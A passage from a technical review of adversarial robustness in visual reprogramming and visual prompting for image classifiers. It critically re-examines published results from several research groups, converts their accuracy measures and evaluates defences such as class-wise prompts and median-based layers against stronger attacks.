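| CIFAR-10, resizing, random | 0.00 (70.13) | 19.58 (40.82) | 4.00 (49.60) | 21.92 (35.19) |
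| CIFAR-10, resizing, fully connected layer | 12.09 (93.84) | 44.39 (74.48) | 38.52 (91.96) | 57.09 (89.62) |
| CIFAR-100, padding, fully connected layer | 0.46 (58.32) | 12.07 (36.35) | 18.40 (44.29) | 25.93 (43.59) |
| CIFAR-100, resizing, fully connected layer | 0.78 (77.28) | 24.55 (52.91) | 22.02 (74.06) | 37.99 (72.88) |
| GTSRB, padding, fully connected layer | 0.57 (65.30) | 17.71 (44.09) | 15.12 (43.36) | 24.92 (42.76) |
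| GTSRB, resizing, fully connected layer | 1.74 (88.70) | 42.66 (87.89) | 20.85 (80.62) | 50.37 (79.88) |

Zhou and colleagues describe the robust accuracy of models with neither defence as nearly zero, which is mostly right. In their full results for XCiT-S12 and ResNet-18 on these tasks, robust accuracy without a defence is below 2% in 46 of 48 combinations. The exceptions are the 12.09% in the table and 8.48% for ResNet-18 on GTSRB, both with resizing and a fully connected layer. Neither is very reassuring. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that always output "cat" would have a robust accuracy of 10%.

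Each defence helps a lot on its own, and combining them usually helps more. With a fully connected layer, the combination gave the highest robust accuracy on all three tasks, for both source models and both input transformations. The combination is less reliable with the simpler mappings. On GTSRB with padding and a random mapping, XCiT-S12 had a robust accuracy of 12.07% with adversarial training alone and 8.19% with both defences.

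The loss in clean accuracy varies widely. On CIFAR-10 with padding, adversarial training of an ordinary source model's prompt and mapping lowered clean accuracy from 80.72% to 53.71%. On GTSRB with resizing, the same training lowered clean accuracy by less than one point and raised robust accuracy by 41 points. Starting from a robust source model often gives a much better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with resizing, the model with both defences had a clean accuracy of 89.62%, about four points below the undefended model.

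A reprogrammed model inherits only part of its source model's robustness. The robust XCiT-S12 classifies 70.60% of ImageNet images correctly and 39.86% under attack, so it keeps about 56% of its correct answers. After ordinary reprogramming with resizing and a fully connected layer, it keeps 42% on CIFAR-10, 30% on CIFAR-100 and 26% on GTSRB. The source model's published robust accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its robust accuracy on a new task.

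### Whether the source model matters more than adversarial training

Zhou and colleagues conclude that adversarial training during reprogramming helps relatively little compared with using a robust source model. In their experiments, adding adversarial training to a robust source generally helped less than switching from an ordinary source to a robust one.

That comparison is unfair to adversarial training, because it measures the effect of adding adversarial training to a model that already has a robust source. On CIFAR-10 with padding and a fully connected layer, a robust source adds 31.7 points when it comes first and 18.2 when added after adversarial training. Adversarial training adds 25.2 points when it comes first and 11.8 when it comes second. A fair comparison takes both defences first or both second, and either way the robust source comes out ahead only if it beats adversarial training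 when each is used alone.

The robust source does better in this example but much worse on GTSRB with resizing, with 20.85% against 42.66%. The table below counts every combination of task, input transformation and label mapping in the published results at $\epsilon = 4/255$, except those in a small medical experiment and the runs with TRADES. The last two rows come from further experiments on larger images, which also added another vision transformer, ViT-S+ConvStem.

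| Source model | Target tasks | Combinations in which a robust source alone did better |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB | 9 of 24 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB | 23 of 24 |
| XCiT-S12 | Flowers102, OxfordPets, SUN397, Food101 | 15 of 16 |
| ViT-S+ConvStem | Flowers102, OxfordPets, SUN397, Food101 | 14 of 16 |

The claim holds for ResNet-18 and for the larger images. For XCiT-S12, it is wrong in most cases on the three main tasks, whose results Zhou and colleagues cite to support it.

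The type of source model and the target task both matter. ResNet-18 and XCiT-S12 give opposite results on the same tasks. The four additional datasets contain photographs of flowers, pets, scenes and food, which Zhou and colleagues resized to 128×128 pixels. On Flowers102, with a full-image prompt and a fully connected layer, adversarial training was useful only when the source model was robust. An ordinary XCiT-S12 had a robust accuracy of just 0.04% after adversarial training, while a robust source model reached 26.46% without adversarial training and 39.93% with it.

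One possible reason is the size of the picture. A 128×128 picture has 49,152 colour values for the attacker to change, 16 times as many as a 32×32 picture, and the attacker can also draw finer patterns. A shortage of training pictures could be another reason, since Flowers102 has only ten per class in its training split, but it can't be the whole explanation. Food101 has 750 per class, more than CIFAR-100, yet adversarial training alone reached only 5.82% there, compared with 24.55% on CIFAR-100.

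Traffic signs, by contrast, look very different from most ImageNet photographs, so a source model's robustness on ImageNet may be less relevant to them, and adversarial training on the signs themselves may help more. Zhou and colleagues similarly attribute larger differences between methods on GTSRB to its distance from ImageNet. Nobody has varied picture size, training data and similarity to ImageNet one at a time, so these explanations are still guesses.

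The size of the perturbation matters too. Zhou and colleagues' robust source models had trained against perturbations of 4/255. When they attacked ResNet-18 at 8/255 instead, and also made the training examples at 8/255, the order on CIFAR-10 with resizing and a fully connected layer reversed:

| Perturbation limit | Adversarial training only | Robust source only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 24.17% | 35.20% | 54.15% |
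| 8/255 | 18.35% | 5.37% | 31.34% |

The source model's robust accuracy on ImageNet fell from 26.07% to 9.88% over the same change. An engineer who downloads a robust model must accept the perturbation limit its developers chose, whereas adversarial training during reprogramming lets the engineer choose a limit that suits the new task.

### Does the number of trainable values limit robustness?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that adversarial training helps little during reprogramming because there are so few values to train. They note that it helps more with a fully connected layer or sample-specific masks, both of which add trainable values.

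Their own results suggest that the position of the trainable values in the chain matters much more than how many there are. A padded prompt around a 32×32 picture has 147,456 trainable values, almost as many as a full-image prompt, which has at most 150,528. Yet with adversarial training only, XCiT-S12 with a fully connected layer reached 25.37% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with padding and 44.39% with resizing. Replacing the random mapping with a fully connected layer adds just 10,010 values to the full-image prompt, and it raised robust accuracy from 19.58% to 44.39%.

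A result from outside reprogramming supports the same conclusion. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a method that finds the small set of weights where adversarial training concentrates and updates only those. Training about 5% of the weights this way gave robust accuracy close to or above that of adversarially training all of them. For ResNet-18, 5% would be nearly 600,000 weights, roughly four times as many values as a prompt contains, so the number of trainable values may still matter. But these weights are inside the model, and reprogramming by definition cannot change them.

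If an engineer is free to choose the label mapping, Zhou and colleagues' results strongly support using a fully connected layer with both defences. On the four datasets with larger pictures, combining the defences again gave the highest robust accuracy in every comparison that used a fully connected layer.

### Robust accuracy without much accuracy

Some of the published robust accuracies are close to meaningless because the models hardly work. On CIFAR-100, where random guessing would be right 1% of the time, XCiT-S12 with padding, a random mapping and both defences had a clean accuracy of 1.27% and a robust accuracy of 0.79%.

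On SUN397, a collection of scene photographs in 397 classes, adversarial training of XCiT-S12 with an iterative mapping gave a clean accuracy of 2.19% and a robust accuracy of 2.19%. Padding and resizing gave the same figures, as did ViT-S+ConvStem with resizing. Training probably collapsed, so that each model predicted a single common class for every image. Attacks cannot change such a model's predictions, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy, but it is useless as a classifier.

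Adversarial training can push a weak model toward a constant answer, because that is an easy way to limit the damage from attacks. Choosing a model by robust accuracy alone is therefore risky. The count of wins above is also weaker evidence than it appears, since some of those comparisons are between two models that barely work. If we keep only the models with a fully connected layer, which are much more accurate on the three main tasks, the robust source alone wins in two of six cases for XCiT-S12 and in five of six for ResNet-18, so the results for the two source models still conflict.

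Zhou and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 on chest X-rays, with 5,309 training images and 624 test images of healthy people and patients with six kinds of lung infection. They say that these results agree with their main conclusions, but one row does not:

| Input and label mapping | Neither defence | Adversarial training only | Robust source only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding, iterative | 0.00 (70.31) | 32.23 (56.30) | 43.95 (66.21) | 49.41 (64.26) |
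| Resizing, iterative | 10.74 (74.80) | 50.30 (54.30) | 33.59 (67.77) | 52.34 (65.04) |
| Padding, fully connected layer | 21.68 (72.07) | 52.61 (64.23) | 46.29 (71.68) | 55.86 (70.51) |
| Resizing, fully connected layer | 40.23 (74.61) | 54.30 (66.79) | 9.57 (71.48) | 55.86 (71.88) |

With resizing and a fully connected layer, the undefended model kept a robust accuracy of 40.23%. Switching to a robust source model lowered it to 9.57%. A hospital that made this switch, skipped adversarial training and did not test the result against attacks would have ended up with a much more fragile classifier without knowing it.

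It is hard to tell how much of the high robust accuracy reflects an ability to distinguish the diagnoses. With resizing, an iterative mapping and adversarial training only, clean accuracy dropped by 20 points to 54.30%, and robust accuracy was four points below that. A model that gave one diagnosis most of the time would produce similar figures if that diagnosis dominated the test set, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how common each diagnosis is.

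### Stronger attacks

PGD can miss adversarial examples when the gradient is close to zero or points in an unhelpful direction. This problem, called gradient masking, makes a model look more robust than it is, so researchers check defences with several kinds of attack.

Zhou and colleagues varied the PGD attack from 1 to 100 steps and $\epsilon$ from 1/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using a robust ResNet-18 and TRADES training. Robust accuracy fell as the attacks became stronger, but the ranking of the reprogramming methods hardly changed.

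They also ran FGSM, Square and AutoAttack on ViT-S+ConvStem with both defences, a full-image prompt and a fully connected layer. Square uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the picture at random and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including Square, and counts a picture as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

| Target task | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-20 | Square | AutoAttack |
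|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 71.69% | 47.18% | 44.08% | 60.42% | 40.89% |
| OxfordPets | 83.04% | 54.36% | 49.33% | 70.81% | 48.42% |
| SUN397 | 67.17% | 38.50% | 26.03% | 55.95% | 30.02% |
| Food101 | 50.34% | 24.88% | 23.15% | 34.88% | 19.26% |

These results mostly suggest that masked gradients were not protecting the models from PGD. If they had been, we would expect Square to do more damage than PGD, but it did much less. On three of the tasks, robust accuracy was one to four points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20.

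On SUN397, robust accuracy was four points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. This is odd, because AutoAttack includes stronger versions of PGD and should normally leave a lower robust accuracy. Zhou and colleagues don't comment on the difference. They may have attacked different training runs or different subsets of the test pictures, and the SUN397 figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

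A more important gap is that the study used AutoAttack only on models with both defences. Its most surprising results are for ordinary source models with adversarial training only, such as the 42.66% on GTSRB. Using TRADES instead raised that figure to 53.66%. With TRADES, resizing and an iterative mapping, an ordinary XCiT-S12 even reached 41.14% robust accuracy on GTSRB, compared with 28.70% for a robust one.

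Without defences, this source model scored nearly zero on the same task, so the prompt and mapping must account for all of the improvement. The prompt could have made the model more robust, because in a nonlinear network it can switch off sensitive units. But training might instead have produced a prompt that shrinks the gradients PGD depends on, while adversarial examples still exist within the perturbation limit. Running AutoAttack on these models would help to distinguish these explanations.

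### Inheritance from robust source models

Zhou and colleagues present their study as the first on adversarial robustness in visual reprogramming, but Li and colleagues had already attacked reprogrammed models in a 2023 preprint. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a prompt learned on a robust source model inherits both the model's robustness and the lower clean accuracy that robust models usually have.

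They reprogrammed one ordinary ImageNet model and three robust ones from different researchers for Flowers102, SVHN (house-number digits) and DTD (textures). Under FGSM, the models with an ordinary source showed no robustness, while those with a robust source showed a good deal but had lower clean accuracy. The three robust models' ranking on ImageNet did not predict their ranking after reprogramming, which fits the uneven inheritance in Zhou and colleagues' results.

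The main experiment covered eight target tasks and three robust source models: ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a wider version of ResNet-50. *Exploring Visual Prompting* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, added a vision transformer. Both versions used only random and iterative label mappings, not the fully connected layer that gave Zhou and colleagues their best results.

Li and colleagues also looked at the prompts. Those learned on ordinary models resembled random noise, whereas those learned on robust models contained recognisable textures and shapes, including something like a bird and a letter Z. Learning a prompt means following the gradient of the loss with respect to pixels, and earlier research had found that these gradients look more like real objects in robust models. The pictures are therefore good evidence that the type of source model affects the prompt, but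 not that the shapes cause the robustness, since a robust source model could produce both independently.

### Converting their adversarial accuracy

Li and colleagues attack only the pictures that the model first classifies correctly, and their "adversarial accuracy" is the share of those that remain correct. To convert this into robust accuracy, which counts all test pictures, multiply it by clean accuracy:

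$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times \text{adversarial accuracy}$$

This makes a large difference when clean accuracy is low. The table shows Li and colleagues' results for a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the converted figure.

| Target task | Label mapping | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Robust accuracy |
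|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Random | 3.53% | 75.07% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Iterative | 11.60% | 65.34% | 7.6% |
| EuroSAT | Random | 50.72% | 46.45% | 23.6% |
| EuroSAT | Iterative | 59.20% | 41.21% | 24.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the model classified only 353 of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and 265 of those stayed correct under attack, which gives the adversarial accuracy of 75.07%. On EuroSAT, the adversarial accuracy with a random mapping is much lower, but the model classifies nine times as many pictures correctly under attack as on CIFAR-100.

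The 2025 version's formula for standard accuracy, which seems to contradict this conversion, must be a misprint. It defines standard accuracy as the share of samples that remain correct under attack, but ordinary source models score as high as 77.51% on this measure, which would make no sense for accuracy under attack.

The conversion also changes one of the findings. Li and colleagues note that the iterative mapping improves clean accuracy but does not guarantee better inheritance of robustness, citing falls in adversarial accuracy on EuroSAT and CIFAR-100. On both tasks, a smaller share of correct answers survives the attack with the iterative mapping, but there are more correct answers to begin with, and robust accuracy rises. The iterative mapping is therefore better in both examples for a user who wants as many right answers as possible under attack.

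### Prompt Boundary Loosening

Li and colleagues propose a way to recover some of the clean accuracy that a robust source model loses, called Prompt Boundary Loosening. It changes how the label mapping reads the source model's outputs:

1. Run the picture and prompt through the frozen source model to get its 1,000 scores.
2. Divide the scores into blocks of equal size.
3. Keep only the highest score in each block, which gives a shorter list.
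4. Match each target class to one block, using a random or iterative mapping as before.
5. Train the prompt in the usual way on the shorter list.

Suppose the source model's scores are 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. Keeping the highest score in each block of two shortens the list to 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. A target class matched to the first label alone would score 0.05, but one matched to the first block scores 0.30. This helps when the source model spreads pictures of one target class over several labels.

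The papers use $\mathcal{T}$ inconsistently. Their formula divides the scores into $\mathcal{T}$ blocks, but they set $\mathcal{T} = 3$ for Flowers102, and three blocks could not represent its 102 classes. They also treat $\mathcal{T} = 1$ as turning the method off. Both choices make sense only if $\mathcal{T}$ is the number of scores in each block. With that meaning, $\mathcal{T} = 4$ gives 250 blocks for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100.

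The method could make the model more or less robust. An attack that moves the highest score from one label to another in the same block no longer changes the answer, just as confusing two dog breeds does no harm if both count as "dog". But an attacker can now cause an error by raising the score of any label in a wrong block. A backdoor can also act through more labels, as with a many-to-one mapping. With blocks of four, 400 source labels can affect a CIFAR-100 prediction instead of 100.

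The method helped a little in practice. Across the 64 combinations of task, mapping and source model in the 2025 version, adversarial accuracy rose in 47, and robust accuracy, converted from those figures, rose in 60. Li and colleagues' choice of measure understates the method's benefit, as they partly acknowledge when they say that a model with more correct answers has more to defend. Still, most gains are small. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with an iterative mapping, robust accuracy rose from 7.6% to 8.8%. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of a padded robust ResNet-18 on the same task, replacing the iterative mapping with a fully connected layer raised robust accuracy much more, from 5.42% to 18.37%.

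Some of the changes are also too small to interpret. On StanfordCars, which has 196 types of car, the vision transformer's adversarial accuracy fell from 24.53% to 11.11% with a random mapping. In a test set of 8,041 pictures, the number still classified correctly under attack fell from 13 to 7. Li and colleagues report no repeated runs or error ranges for these results.

They believe that the method works by making the source model's complicated decision boundaries easier to learn from. As evidence, they show that training on EuroSAT and GTSRB starts with higher confidence and a lower loss. However, the higher initial confidence is partly automatic, because the highest score in a block of labels is always at least as high as the score of any single label in it. Better clean accuracy at the end of training is more convincing evidence, and the method usually improved it for ordinary source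 models too.

### Is adversarial training of the prompt worth the time?

Li and colleagues also tried adversarial training of the prompt while keeping a robust ResNet-50 frozen, with an iterative mapping. This took about six times as long per pass over the data and about 1.5 times the computing resources, which they call "intolerable". They also argue that it lowers clean accuracy, which is already poor, and sometimes adds almost no robustness.

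Converting their figures to robust accuracy gives a mixed picture:

| Target task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Loosening | Loosening and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 6.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 10.1% |
| DTD | 7.9% | 9.1% | 10.4% | 9.9% |
| OxfordPets | 10.5% | 9.2% | 12.9% | 12.0% |

Without loosening, adversarial training increased the number of test pictures classified correctly under attack by about 62 of 2,463 in Flowers102 and about 20 of 1,692 in DTD, but reduced it by about 46 of 3,669 in OxfordPets. Their reported adversarial accuracy for Flowers102 rises from 34.36% to 53.27%, a gain of 19 points, but the additional pictures make up only 2.5% of the test set. With loosening, which has almost no downside, adversarial training improves only Flowers102. On these results, their objection is reasonable.

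Adversarial training inherently takes longer because every PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the whole source model. Making each adversarial example takes ten steps and learning from it takes one more, so training needs about eleven such passes per example instead of one. Freezing the source model's weights avoids updating and storing new ones, but it doesn't reduce the computation the attacks need.

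However, the extra computation is needed only once, during training, and the finished model runs as fast as any other. The benefit also depends on the label mapping, which Li and colleagues did not vary in this test. Zhou and colleagues compared mappings, and with padding and an iterative mapping they also found almost no benefit on OxfordPets, where adding adversarial training to a robust XCiT-S12 changed its robust accuracy from 30.82% to 30.85%. When a fully connected layer replaced the iterative mapping, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 28.32% to 37.23%.

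In the same results, adversarial training did little harm to clean accuracy, at least with a fully connected layer. On OxfordPets with padding, it raised clean accuracy slightly, from 77.37% to 78.00%. On CIFAR-10 with resizing, it lowered the robust XCiT-S12's clean accuracy by about two points. The two groups' results are compatible because adversarial training gives a poor trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy with a one-to-one mapping on these tasks, but often a good one with a fully connected layer.

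### Comparing the two sets of results

Both groups took robust ResNets from RobustBench, a public collection, and credit the same 2020 work by Salman and colleagues, so they probably used the same weights. The table compares their results for a robust ResNet-18 with ordinary training and an iterative mapping. The "surviving share" is what Li and colleagues call adversarial accuracy; for Zhou and colleagues, it is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

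| Target task | Experiment | Clean accuracy | Surviving share | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Li and colleagues | 11.60% | 65% | 7.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Zhou and colleagues, padding | 8.96% | 60% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Zhou and colleagues, resizing | 31.77% | 32% | 10.3% |
| GTSRB | Li and colleagues | 17.47% | 69% | 12.0% |
| GTSRB | Zhou and colleagues, padding | 10.30% | 70% | 7.2% |
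| GTSRB | Zhou and colleagues, resizing | 35.46% | 22% | 7.9% |

Even within Zhou and colleagues' results, whether padding or resizing looks more robust depends on the measure. Padding keeps about twice as large a share of its accuracy under attack as resizing does on CIFAR-100, and about three times as large a share on GTSRB, but its robust accuracy is lower on both. Converting the figures to the same measure fixes this problem but not the difference in attacks. Li and colleagues used one-step FGSM. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on Flowers102, OxfordPets and Food101, robust accuracy was about six points higher under that attack than under AutoAttack. Li and colleagues also do not state their $\epsilon$. When Zhou and colleagues doubled theirs to 8/255, the robust accuracy of one ResNet-18 fell from 35.20% to 5.37%, so an unknown $\epsilon$ could account for almost any gap between the two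 groups' results.

The comparisons within each study are more reliable. Using different attacks, measures and training procedures, both studies found that reprogrammed models are usually fragile when the source model is ordinary and usually less fragile when it is robust. The two studies probably share some robust ResNets, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two fully independent studies would provide, although the vision transformers broaden the evidence. All of the evidence concerns small perturbations of images and source models trained on ImageNet.

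Nobody appears to have repeated either group's experiments as of October 2026. In its review of earlier work, *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* (2025) cites just two papers on the robustness of reprogramming, one of them by Zhou and colleagues. Larger studies have looked at related methods. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) covers 231 models and seven ways of adapting a trained model, with about 2,100 measurements of adversarial robustness, but these methods train weights or added layers rather than a prompt on the input.

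The closest alternative keeps the source model frozen and replaces the fixed prompt with a network that processes each picture first. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes an auto-encoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, trained for robustness without access to the source model. The paper reports better robustness on the new tasks. Unlike a fixed prompt, an auto-encoder can respond to the perturbation in each picture, but an attacker who knows about the auto-encoder can include it in the attack.

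## Attempts to make a frozen model robust on its own task

Adversarial training for a new task has to teach the reprogrammed model the task and make it robust at the same time. Some researchers have tried the easier problem of making a frozen model robust on a task it already does well. One group added prompts to the input, and another changed the calculations inside the network.

### One prompt for every picture

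In *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022) were the first to try visual prompts as a defence against adversarial examples. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 94.92%, and kept it on the same task. The model's labels already fitted that task, so they didn't need to train a label mapping.

They began with a single prompt $\delta$, which they added to the pixel values of every picture. Writing $\gamma$ for the attacker's perturbation, they chose $\delta$ to minimise

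$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda\,\ell(f_S(x+\delta),y) + \max_{\|\gamma\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(f_S(x+\gamma+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second rewards correct answers under attack. They weighted the two terms equally by setting $\lambda$ to 1, and generated the training attacks with 10-step PGD at $\epsilon = 8/255$.

The prompt raised robust accuracy from 0% to 16.90%, but clean accuracy fell to 27.75%. A model that always answered "cat" would score 10% on both measures. An ordinary prompt, trained only on unaltered pictures, added no robustness.

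Chen and colleagues conclude that one pattern has too little capacity to counter perturbations that an attacker tailors to each picture. This agrees with the theoretical argument that a fixed prompt can help only by making the network less sensitive in general. In this experiment, the model lost most of its accuracy when its sensitivity was modestly reduced.

### A prompt for each class

Their next idea was to learn ten prompts, one per class. The truck prompt, for example, should help the model recognise pictures of trucks. But a picture's class is unknown when its prompt has to be chosen.

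Chen and colleagues therefore try every prompt. Let $s_i^{(k)}$ be the model's confidence in class $i$ when the picture carries the prompt for class $k$. The model looks at how confident it is in "cat" with the cat prompt, in "truck" with the truck prompt and so on, and its answer is the class with the highest of these values:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_k \; s_k^{(k)}$$

Training each prompt separately on pictures of its own class made this rule fail badly. A cat prompt trained only on cats can learn to make the model answer "cat" whatever the picture shows, which Chen and colleagues compare to a backdoor trigger. Every prompt then pushes the model toward its own class, and the model often picks the wrong one. Clean accuracy was 19.69%, even lower than with a single prompt.

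Their finished method, class-wise adversarial visual prompting (C-AVP), trains the prompts together and adds three penalties. For a picture whose true class is $y$, and a wrong class $k$, the penalties grow with these differences:

- $s_k^{(k)} - s_y^{(y)}$, which is positive when the selection rule prefers the wrong class. The penalty uses the wrong class with the highest confidence.
- $s_k^{(k)} - s_y^{(k)}$, which is positive when a wrong prompt makes the model favour that prompt's class over the true one.
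- $s_y^{(k)} - s_y^{(y)}$, which is positive when a wrong prompt supports the true class better than the right prompt does.

Each penalty stops falling once the difference reaches −0.1, so training does not keep widening margins that are already safe.

Suppose a truck picture gets 0.90 for "truck" with the truck prompt. With the cat prompt, it gets 0.95 for "cat" and 0.05 for "truck". The selection rule compares 0.90 with 0.95 and wrongly answers "cat". The three differences are 0.05, 0.90 and −0.85, so nearly all of the total penalty comes from the second one, which trains the cat prompt to stop making the model classify trucks as cats.

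In Chen and colleagues' tests, the second penalty was also the most useful on its own, raising clean accuracy from 19.69% to 40.01%. The third alone lowered it slightly. The first two together raised it to 57.03%, almost as high as with all three.

| Prompt | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-10 | Robust accuracy, PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.92% | 0% | 0% |
| One prompt, ordinary training | 94.48% | 0% | 0% |
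| One prompt, adversarial training | 27.75% | 16.90% | 16.70% |
| One per class, trained separately | 19.69% | 13.91% | 13.58% |
| C-AVP | 57.57% | 34.75% | 33.63% |

C-AVP is about twice as good as the single adversarially trained prompt on both measures, but it still lowers clean accuracy by 37 points, which few users would accept.

C-AVP's main advantage was speed. Chen and colleagues compared it with three earlier test-time defences, which protect a finished model while it is in use, usually by cleaning up each input or adjusting the model. C-AVP took 1.4 times as long as the undefended model, while the fastest of the other defences took 59 times as long, hence the reported 42-fold speed-up. But that defence had a much higher robust accuracy than C-AVP (50.6% against 34.8%) and about the same clean accuracy (56.1%). Another defence took 176 times as long as the undefended model but reached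 91.1% clean accuracy and 40.3% robust accuracy.

The speed also depends on the number of classes. C-AVP runs ten copies of each CIFAR-10 picture, one for each class, and since this took only 1.4 times as long, the hardware presumably processed them in parallel. An ImageNet classifier would need 1,000 copies.

### What happens when the attacker knows the prompts

Chen and colleagues describe their test pictures as adversarial examples "against the victim model", meaning the frozen ResNet-18. They report no attack that accounts for the selection rule. Their robust accuracy may therefore measure how well the prompts disrupt perturbations designed for the same network without prompts. An attacker who had the prompts would design perturbations for the prompted network instead.

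Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked C-AVP again in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Phase and Amplitude-aware Prompting*, while testing their own rival defence. They also used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon = 8/255$ for AutoAttack. The table gives their results for C-AVP and for a test in which they blurred the pictures and used no prompt.

| Defence on an ordinary ResNet-18 | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
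|---|---|---|---|
| C-AVP, prompt chosen from the unprompted prediction | AutoAttack | 92.67% | 0.61% |
| C-AVP, its own selection rule | AutoAttack | 52.17% | 32.26% |
| C-AVP, retrained | 20 steps, using the prompts | 77.74% | 0.01% |
| Blurring only | AutoAttack | 70.57% | 25.92% |

The 0.61% comes from their main comparison, which is unfair to C-AVP because they apparently let the model classify the picture without a prompt and then added the prompt for the predicted class. If the attack makes the model classify a truck as a cat, this adds the cat prompt and reinforces the error. With its own rule for choosing the prompt, C-AVP did about as well as Chen and colleagues had reported.

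However, AutoAttack seems to have targeted the network alone in these tests, since Xu and colleagues treat attacks that use the prompts as a separate case. The blurring result shows that such a test is easy to do well on. Blurring involves no training, but it came within about six points of C-AVP's robust accuracy and had much better clean accuracy. It also beat C-AVP under the two other attacks they tried, by ten points under one and less than a point under the other.

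When Xu and colleagues computed the attack with the prompts in place, C-AVP's robust accuracy was 0.01%, or about one of the 10,000 test pictures. This is strong evidence against the method, but it has gaps. Xu and colleagues had a competing method, and they retrained C-AVP for this test. The retrained version's clean accuracy was 20 points higher than the original's, so it may have given up some robustness for accuracy. Their attack also uses only the prompt for the true class. An attacker who exploited the selection rule would try to make the largest $s_k^{(k)}$ among the wrong classes exceed $s_y^{(y)}$, and that attack should be at least as strong. Someone should run it on the original prompts. Until then, there is no good reason to rely on C-AVP against an informed attacker.

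Xu and colleagues' own defence did better, though it is a different kind of prompt. A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Their method learns changes to both for each class, but on ordinary source models it gave the amplitude changes a weight of zero, so only the phase changes had an effect. Shifting the phase of each wave by a fixed amount is a linear filter, like a blur, so it changes the attacker's perturbation along with the picture, which an added pattern cannot do.

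This defence's robust accuracy was 27.95% under a 20-step attack that used the prompts, and 17.64% under 40 steps. The drop suggests that a longer attack would lower accuracy further.

Another experiment applied C-AVP to a ResNet-18 that had already been adversarially trained. The model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.94% without prompts and 45.79% with them. It stayed at about 45% when the attack used the prompts, so nearly all the robustness came from the source model's weights.

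### Changing the calculation inside the network

Hou, Torkamani and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning*, ask whether a trained model can become more robust without any change to its parameters. Their method changes how the network uses its weights. Despite the name, it uses no visual prompt or label mapping.

Most layers of a neural network multiply inputs by weights and add up the products:

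$$z = \sum_{d=1}^{D} a_d x_d$$

This sum is $D$ times the average product. An average is also the value that minimises the total squared distance to a set of numbers, so the layer in effect solves

$$\min_z \sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(\frac{z}{D} - a_d x_d\Big)^2$$

Squaring gives extreme values a large influence. Hou and colleagues replace the squared distance with the absolute distance, which turns the average into a median. If the products are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the sum and five times the median are both 15. If an attacker changes the 5 to 25, the sum becomes 35, but five times the median is still 15.

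They approximate the median with repeated weighted averages:

$$z_{new} = D\,\frac{\sum_d w_d a_d x_d}{\sum_d w_d}, \qquad w_d = \frac{1}{|a_d x_d - z_{old}/D|}$$

The calculation starts from the ordinary sum and gives less weight to products far from the current average. In the example, the attacked average is 7, so the product of 25 gets a weight of 1/18 while the product of 4 gets 1/3. One step lowers the output from 35 to about 20, and further steps bring it closer to 15.

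The median protects well against large changes to a few values, but the usual attack on images makes small changes to every value. If the attacker raises each of the five products by 0.5, the average and the median both rise by 0.5, and the layer's output is 17.5 either way. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their method works less well against these attacks.

A median can also discard useful information, and the errors may build up from layer to layer. Each layer therefore outputs a mixture, $\lambda$ times the ordinary sum plus $1-\lambda$ times the robust version. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in Chen and colleagues' formula.) Hou and colleagues offer three ways of setting it, which they call paradigms:

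- Paradigm 1 keeps the weights frozen and uses one fixed $\lambda$ for all layers.
- Paradigm 2 keeps the weights frozen and learns a separate $\lambda$ for each layer.
- Paradigm 3 learns each $\lambda$ and also fine-tunes the weights.

They tested all three on CIFAR-10 with PGD, using a ResNet-18 with an eighth of the usual width to save computation:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
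|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified ($\lambda$ = 1) | 67.89% | 41.46% | 16.99% |
| Paradigm 1, $\lambda$ = 0.9 | 59.23% | 40.03% | 23.05% |
| Paradigm 1, $\lambda$ = 0.8 | 40.79% | 28.32% | 20.27% |
| Paradigm 2 | 69.08% | 44.09% | 24.94% |
| Paradigm 3 | 71.79% | 50.89% | 39.58% |

The unmodified network already had a robust accuracy of 41.46%. An ordinary ResNet-18 scores about zero at this perturbation limit, so this one had almost certainly been adversarially trained before the experiment, although Hou and colleagues do not say so. The results therefore show how much the method adds to an already robust model, but give little evidence about whether it would make a non-robust model robust.

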